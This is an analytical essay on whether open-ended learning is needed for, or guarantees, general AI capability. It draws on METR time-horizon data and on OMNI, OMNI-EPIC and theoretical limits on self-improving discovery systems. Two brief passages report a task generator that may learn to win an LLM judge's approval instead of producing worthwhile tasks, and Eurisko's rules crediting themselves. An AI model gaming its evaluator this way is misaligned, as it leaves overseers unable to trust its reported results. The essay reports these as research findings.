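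Similarly, when models designed new evaluations of AI in a METR test, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work too. Newer models reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

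Everyday work may be harder for models than benchmark scores would indicate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google with the time horizons predicted from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models are therefore broadly but unevenly capable, and a long time horizon on software tasks doesn't carry over to every kind of work.

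### Did scaling on passive data plateau?

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues predicted that the trend of improving models on passive data "by scaling alone will soon plateau" and that it would not be enough to reach artificial superintelligence. If the first prediction meant that AI progress in general would slow down, it was wrong, because METR's time horizons have grown faster since then.

| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in a year at that rate |
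|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Reported in November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The long-run figure comes from METR (2026), and the figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025). METR has changed its tasks over time, so the rates aren't perfectly comparable, and the estimates for the longest tasks are imprecise. In early 2026, METR estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even so, the speed-up surprised people who follow the figures closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative,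 as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

But the prediction was only about passive data and scaling, and developers also used other methods. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds a clear acceleration in several measures of capability that seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. This is roughly what one would expect if the extra progress came from training with verifiers rather than from more text.

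Greenblatt's evidence also gives the prediction some support. By August 2025, developers had completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, and none had brought a very large jump in ability. But those models had also received much more reinforcement learning, so their results don't isolate the effect of passive data, and slower returns would not amount to a plateau.

The narrow prediction is therefore still unproven. AI companies could test it by giving the same tests to successive generations of their existing models, as they stood at the end of pretraining. If the newest did little better than the one before despite much more data and computing power, Hughes and colleagues would have been right about passive scaling. Their claim that passive scaling won't reach ASI is harder to test, because no frontier developer now relies on it alone.

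### The reply from human culture

Someone who thinks open-ended learning is necessary can still make the weaker claim that a general system needs an open-ended process somewhere in its history, and that for language models this process was human culture. Hughes and colleagues make a related point when they describe human discoverers as standing on "giant human datasets", a phrase of Clune's. They also think models trained on such data have learned a sense of what people find interesting.

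Pretraining could pass on the results of human exploration, much as distillation passes on the results of reinforcement learning on a smaller scale. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the student model learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which had acquired much of its reasoning skill through reinforcement learning. The student didn't have to repeat that process, because the solutions already contained the results.

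This reply is probably right about where much of the models' ability comes from, but it implies that the learner itself doesn't need changing challenges. It also applies to pocket calculators and chess programs, which are products of human culture but narrow. An open-ended process in a system's history therefore can't explain why language models are general and calculators aren't. The explanation must include how much of human culture the models learned from.

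There is also no obvious way to test the reply. A test would need data as rich as human writing but produced by a process that wasn't open-ended, and nobody has such data. If the reply is right, pretrained models should be weak wherever people seldom write down how they did something. Research judgement is a plausible example, but it is also hard to check automatically, so models could instead be bad at it because reinforcement learning has had little feedback to learn from.

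### The reply from later training

Another defence of the 2021 claim is that the most impressive results came after pretraining, from methods that are at least partly open-ended. No pretrained model found the fluid-flow proof just by continuing text. The timing of the acceleration is also consistent with this defence, as is the strength of models in mathematics and programming, where verifiers are easiest to build.

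This defence concedes that models became broad before the partly open-ended training began. It leaves only a claim about reaching a higher level, which is closer to what Hughes and colleagues argue about ASI. Even that claim needs qualifying, because the training is only partly open-ended. A model that practises on a fixed set of problems with known answers is learning from experience, but its challenges adapt only in that easy problems stop affecting it. The gains may come more from a reliable verifier than from a changing supply of tasks. Absolute Zero's lead of 1.8 points over training on collected problems is the most direct comparison here, and it suggests that the changing supply added little at that scale.

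The defence is more convincing if we count the company around the model as part of the learner. Developers find out what a model does badly, build environments for it, train the next model and start again. The challenges then keep changing in response to the learner, although people make many of the changes. In Patel's discussion, Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, describes a future in which AI becomes extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment but still fails to generalise. Millidge thinks this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation. In such a future, progress would depend on people continuing to supply new environments.

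AI systems are taking over part of that work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up, and saw no strong diminishing returns. A loop in which models help to design their successors' training could be open-ended in a way that no single stage of training is. Even so, METR's finding would be evidence that such a loop speeds up progress, not that generality requires one, because nobody has run a comparable company without one. Outsiders also can't examine the case closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration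 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

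## Why does open-endedness not guarantee generality?

Language models became broad without open-ended learning. Some open-ended systems, meanwhile, keep producing things that are new and instructive but can do only one kind of task. These systems are a problem for the claim that open-ended learning is sufficient to produce general capability.

### Open-ended but narrow

Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo as an example of a system that is open-ended but not general. Its successive versions kept surprising expert players, who learned from them but still lost to later versions. However, no version could play draughts.

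Self-play changes the opponent but never the rules, so training strengthens whatever wins at Go and doesn't reward any other skill. Hughes and colleagues point out that the rules also help, because they keep the search small enough for the program to make discoveries. People find those discoveries interesting largely because people invented the game. Being limited to Go was therefore part of what made AlphaGo open-ended.

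Go is finite, so AlphaGo would eventually run out of discoveries. But even a process that stayed open-ended forever would not have to become general, because a narrow subject can be endless. With Zhu and Van Roy's endless row of switches, an agent could keep learning about switches forever without learning anything else.

Another reply is that a system might learn how to improve itself, and that this skill would carry over to other tasks. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* edits its own software and uses its score on programming tasks as a measure of how well it can improve itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) observes that this only works when the test tasks and self-modification require similar skills. Practice at translating poems, for example, would do little to help a system edit its own code. Earlier systems of this kind have therefore improved mainly at programming.

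### A vast task space can lack whole kinds of task

A system can't practise a task that its environment can't express, and a large number of tasks doesn't guarantee variety. A program that sets addition exercises using two whole numbers below one million can produce a trillion exercises, none of which involves division. Raising the limit to one billion would multiply the number of exercises by a million and still add no division. Allowing division with numbers below 100 would add only about 10,000 exercises, but it would introduce a new kind of task.

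The same limit applies to XLand, whose enormous total comes mostly from combining a few building blocks, and to POET's obstacle courses.

The best reply is to let the system write its own environments, which is the aim of *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024). A language model is given an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed, and describes a new one, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. A model then writes Python code for the simulated world, the rewards and the conditions that end an attempt. A check discards the task if it adds nothing interesting to the most similar ones in the archive. An agent trains on each remaining task, and the result goes into the archive.

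Python can express any computation, so in principle this method could produce any environment that a computer can simulate, an ability Clune calls Darwin completeness. In practice, Faldor and colleagues used a single physics simulator and a robot with six actions, including jumping and turning. In one run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at six. In a longer demonstration of 200 rounds, the researchers skipped training and assumed that the agents would succeed at every task.

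OMNI-EPIC also shows that a richer environment doesn't necessarily produce a more general agent. It trains a separate specialist for each task, usually starting from an agent that has learned a similar one. The collection of skills grows, but Faldor and colleagues offer no evidence that any agent can generalise across the tasks. They suggest training a single agent on all of them, as AdA's developers did in XLand 2.0. The result would depend on the learner as well as the supply of tasks.

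### Endless novelty can be useless

If an environment can express almost anything, most of the tasks it can generate will be useless. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins may spend its effort on "obscure theorems, useless proteins". An automatic curriculum that favours learning progress doesn't prevent this, because an agent can make real progress on trivial tasks. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical agent that keeps learning to lay out silverware in slightly different ways for ever.

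Their remedy is to ask a language model which tasks people would find interesting. They tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 worthwhile tasks, 90 repetitive ones such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 at which the agent always failed. If GPT-3 classified a task as boring, the system cut that task's selection weight to a thousandth. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

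| How the system chose tasks | Worthwhile tasks learned, out of 15 | All tasks learned, out of 105 possible ones |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 14 | 82 |

GPT-3's guidance about relevance clearly helped the agents, which even learned more of the repetitive tasks that the filter steered them away from. But the boring tasks were easy to spot because they were near copies of the others, and GPT-3's instructions included examples of good choices. Recognising that "collect seven wood" is repetitive is much easier than working out which obscure theorem will matter in 50 years.

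A language model learns what counts as interesting from human writing, so it will probably favour subjects that people already care about. But according to the stepping-stone argument, the most valuable discoveries are often ones whose use nobody has recognised. Cao and Yang add that an idea can look useless because the setting where it would be useful doesn't exist yet. Science partly avoids this problem because many researchers follow their own curiosity. Systems that all relied on the same language model would lose some of that diversity.

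Zhang and colleagues also expect the judge to become less reliable once a system trains against it. A task generator rewarded for the judge's approval may learn to win approval instead of finding worthwhile tasks. They suggest correcting the judge with human feedback as often as necessary, which would put people back into the process.

The same bias can affect how researchers measure success. Faldor and colleagues report that OMNI-EPIC kept producing interesting new tasks for as long as their budget allowed, but they used a foundation model to judge what was interesting in that measurement too. They can't rule out that some of the environments resemble ones in the model's training data, although they searched online and found no copies.

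A system could avoid relying on human taste by seeking compression progress, the amount by which a discovery shortens the description of what the system has already observed. If a new pattern reduces 1,000 bits of observations to 900, the discovery scores 100 points. Random noise scores zero because no pattern shortens its description. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) argues that a truly open-ended system can't depend on people to filter its ideas, but accepts that generating material that leads to continued progress remains an open problem. Compression progress also doesn't measure relevance, so a system could keep finding elegant patterns in useless theorems.

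### Telling discoveries from mistakes

A system that can't recognise its mistakes may produce endless novelty without learning anything true. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that generating ideas has become very easy, and that the difficulty now is keeping a way to discover when the system's current beliefs are wrong.

Self-criticism is often too weak to sustain improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which models stopped improving their own text after a few rounds and often failed to correct an error even when told where it was. Those models are now old, but a model may still judge its work using the same mistaken beliefs that it used to write it.

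Even a good external verifier can become inadequate as a system makes progress. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a system that generates candidates, keeps those that a verifier accepts, and retrains on the collection. Errors make up roughly this share of the new material it accepts:

$$f \approx \frac{\delta U}{rM + \delta U}.$$

$M$ is the share of candidates that are correct and new, and $U$ is the share that are wrong. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability $r$ and a wrong one with probability $\delta$.

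Suppose the system generates 10,000 candidates a round, and the verifier accepts every correct one but also 1% of the wrong ones.

| | Early round | Late round |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and new | 1,000 | 10 |
| Correct but already known | 4,000 | 4,990 |
| Wrong | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong but accepted | 50 | 50 |
| Errors as a share of new material accepted | 5% | 83% |

The share of errors rises because the system has used up the easy discoveries, even though the verifier is as accurate as before. To bring that share back to its early level, the verifier would have to accept no more than one in 10,000 wrong candidates. Avestimehr and colleagues call this problem the contamination trap. Retraining can make it worse, because each accepted error may make similar errors more likely.

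How much this matters depends on the field. A proof checker such as Lean accepts no false proofs, so a system that proves formal theorems avoids this problem, although people still have to check that it is proving the right statement. Laboratory tests of new molecules are sometimes wrong, and a test of a scientific hypothesis may take years. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes the code that decides whether an agent has succeeded, and the code's judgements matched those of humans 72.7% of the time.

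The range of a system's verifiers limits the range of its abilities, however many new challenges it receives. Systems may learn to build better verifiers, for example by writing tests for new programs. That would help, but they will still tend to improve most where their answers are easiest to check.

### Can a system get beyond its starting range?

With a perfect verifier, there may still be discoveries that a system never reaches. Avestimehr and colleagues show this for systems in which retraining never makes an impossible output possible. They define a generator's support as the set of outputs that it has some chance of producing. Let $Q_t$ be the generator after $t$ rounds, $\mathcal{K}$ the set of all valid discoveries, and $\mathcal{K}^+_\infty$ the valid discoveries that the system ever makes. Then

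$$\text{if } \operatorname{supp}(Q_{t+1}) \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(Q_t) \text{ for all } t, \quad \text{then } \mathcal{K}^+_\infty \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(Q_0) \cap \mathcal{K}.$$

An output with zero probability never appears, so the verifier cannot accept it. By assumption, retraining doesn't raise its probability above zero, so it never appears in later rounds either.

For example, suppose a system has to find ways to make 12 from two digits between 1 and 9, but its generator can only write a plus sign between them. There are seven correct sums, such as 5 + 7, and four correct products, such as 3 × 4. The system may find all seven sums, and retraining on them makes it better at writing sums, but it will never find a product.

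Language models give almost every output a nonzero probability, so Avestimehr and colleagues suggest considering effective support instead, meaning the outputs a system has a realistic chance of generating with the computing power available. If the generator wrote 3 × 4 once in a billion attempts, the theorem would no longer exclude that answer, but a system limited to a million attempts would almost certainly miss it.

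Retraining can probably widen a neural network's effective range, because networks generalise. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models trained on their own solutions learned to solve harder problems than those they had started with. The method only works if a model can already handle problems slightly harder than the ones it has seen. It failed for multiplication until the researchers broke the calculation into intermediate steps. The models produced only the solutions, not the problems.

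*Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) describes a training method that comes closer to the theorem's assumption. A model writes small simulators of cause and effect, and a program checks them and computes the correct answers for training. The learner can learn only the mechanisms in the accepted simulators. It learns little if those simulators are valid but repetitive, and it stops improving once they stop becoming more varied. The experiment covered only one round of self-improvement, which is too few to tell how soon that would happen.

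Retraining can also make a system less likely to find answers it could have found at the start. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of proposing some undiscovered answer, and each round of retraining halves that chance by favouring answers it has already found. If it makes one proposal per round, its total chance of finding the answer is at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + ... = 2%, however long it trains.

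Avestimehr and colleagues show that a system can avoid this by anchoring each new generator to a fixed one, such as the original pretrained model. If anchoring kept the chance of finding the answer at 0.1% or more in every round, the system would almost certainly find it eventually. Anchoring keeps the original range available but does not widen it.

Each new discovery also tends to take more attempts than the last. Avestimehr and colleagues consider a case where the chance of making the $j$th most likely discovery is proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1. The number of attempts needed to make $D$ different discoveries then grows in proportion to $D^\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 2, finding ten times as many takes about 100 times as many attempts, because the system keeps rediscovering the easy ones.

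Unlike the system in the theorem, real systems can search the web, run experiments and take advice from people, and any of these could introduce the missing multiplication sign. The theorem therefore applies only to closed loops. It also treats discoveries as items to find one at a time, which leaves out changes such as a new way of measuring something. Still, it explains why an open-ended process needn't broaden a narrow system. AlphaGo's self-play could generate nothing but Go moves, so more of it would have made the system better only at Go.

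### New concepts and new standards

Cao and Yang describe two related obstacles, which they call the vocabulary gap and the verifier gap. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing a concept instead of recombining existing ones. They imagine a model that has never been exposed to mathematics and is shown scenes with five apples, seven chairs and three people. To close the gap, the model would have to form the concept of number and keep it for later use. They say no current system does this.

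Old terms can in principle express new concepts, since a textbook can define entropy in words the reader already knows. But it is hard to find that definition among countless useless ones, so this gap resembles the limit on effective support.

The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping. Sometimes the standard is clear but the answer takes years, as in drug trials. In harder cases, the concept's value depends on questions that nobody can ask without it. Entropy, for example, proved valuable through the theories and technologies that people later built with it, not through a high score on an existing test.

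Two early AI programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat illustrate why open-endedness does not guarantee generality. The Automated Mathematician modified small programs and seemed to discover many mathematical concepts. A later analysis that Cao and Yang cite attributed much of this success to the programming language, in which random changes often produced meaningful mathematics. The other program, Eurisko, could also revise its rules for deciding what was worth pursuing. Some of its rules credited themselves without contributing anything useful.

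Cao and Yang suggest using temporary standards, such as how much a concept shortens existing explanations, and correcting them when real results arrive. They also suggest keeping a concept only if removing it would make the system perform worse. Both proposals are sensible, but Cao and Yang present their framework as mainly conceptual, so it doesn't prove that current methods can't close either gap. In practice, people supply many of the concepts and standards that discovery systems use. The gaps matter most for the claim that an open-ended system could become general without such help.

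### Can a finite system be an endless source of novelty?

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, argue that no finite system can keep generating new information by itself. Their theorem covers any system with a fixed starting state $\sigma_0$ and a fixed computable rule $\Theta$ for getting from one state to the next. Let $H_n$ be its history up to step $n$, and let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A program can reproduce the whole history from the rule, the starting state and the number of steps, so

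$$K(H_n) \le K(\Theta, \sigma_0) + 2\log_2 n + \text{a constant}.$$

If every step added at least $c$ bits of information that no program could derive from the earlier history, then

$$K(H_n) \ge K(H_0) + cn.$$

The lower bound grows much faster than the upper bound and eventually exceeds it, which is a contradiction. Suppose the rule and starting state take 1,000 bits to describe and each step is supposed to add one bit. After 1,100 steps, the history should contain at least 1,100 bits of information, but about 1,020 bits, plus the constant, are enough to reproduce it. The system must eventually stop adding new information at that rate.

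The theorem uses a strict sense of novelty. AlphaGo's training code, data and random seeds together form a finite description from which every version of the program can be computed, yet those versions still surprised experts, who couldn't do the computation in their heads. Hegelich and colleagues accept that a short program can keep producing results that look new to an observer, so the theorem doesn't rule out open-endedness as Hughes and colleagues define it. Incompressible information also isn't necessarily useful. A system that kept adding the results of coin tosses to its memory would almost certainly meet the theorem's information requirement without discovering anything.

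Hegelich and colleagues propose that a system could escape the limit by changing its language, its rules or its description of itself, or by taking in outside information. But if a fixed program decides how the language and rules change, that program and its starting state still fully specify the system, so the theorem still applies. Of these routes, only taking in outside information reliably avoids the limit.

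They reach a similar conclusion about groups, because a fixed number of finite agents is a larger finite system. They therefore give the group a shared memory with no fixed maximum size, which prevents the group from running out of states and repeating itself. By the theorem's reasoning, however, new information still has to come from outside the group and its memory.

Most deployed AI systems receive outside information from users, the web or experiments, so the theorem applies more closely to an agent sealed inside a simulator. Even for such an agent, the theorem limits endless novelty but does not rule out general competence. Hegelich and colleagues extend the same limit to individual people, who are generally capable despite having finite memories.

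### What else a general system needs

Open-ended learning provides a stream of new challenges, but to become general, a system would also need an environment that includes the right kinds of task, a verifier to separate discoveries from errors, and something to guide it towards tasks that matter.

It would also need a learner that can retain and combine what it learns. Avestimehr and colleagues show that an anchored system will eventually find every valid answer in a finite domain, but they assume it never loses one it has found, and neural networks do forget. The learning-progress curriculum in OMNI allows for this by returning to tasks the agent has started to do worse on. OMNI-EPIC avoids the problem by training a separate agent for each task, so no agent has all the skills. A single network would need enough capacity for all of them, and the size of AdA's network was one reason its progress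 slowed.

At present, people often supply what is missing. Avestimehr and colleagues estimate how much they help by multiplying three effects:

$$A_H = A_{\text{guide}} \times A_{\text{verify}} \times A_{\text{gen}}.$$

An expert can help an AI system make more discoveries by guiding the search, checking the results and contributing new ideas. Suppose the expert's guidance triples the share of candidates that are correct and new, and expert review raises the share of those that pass from 50% to 75%. The system then makes 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times as many discoveries, even if the expert contributes no ideas. This estimate applies when new discoveries are rare and the expert and the AI seldom find the same ones. By the same reasoning, a better verifier alone won't lead to many discoveries if the system almost never proposes anything new and correct.

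A defender could define "open-ended learning" to include all these ingredients. That would make the sufficiency claim more plausible, but it would no longer be a claim about a continuing supply of new challenges. OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and SIMA 2 also get much of their guidance from foundation models that were already broad, and OMNI-EPIC and SIMA 2 get their verifiers from such models too. Even if systems like these produced a general agent, that wouldn't show that open-ended learning could create generality from a narrow start.
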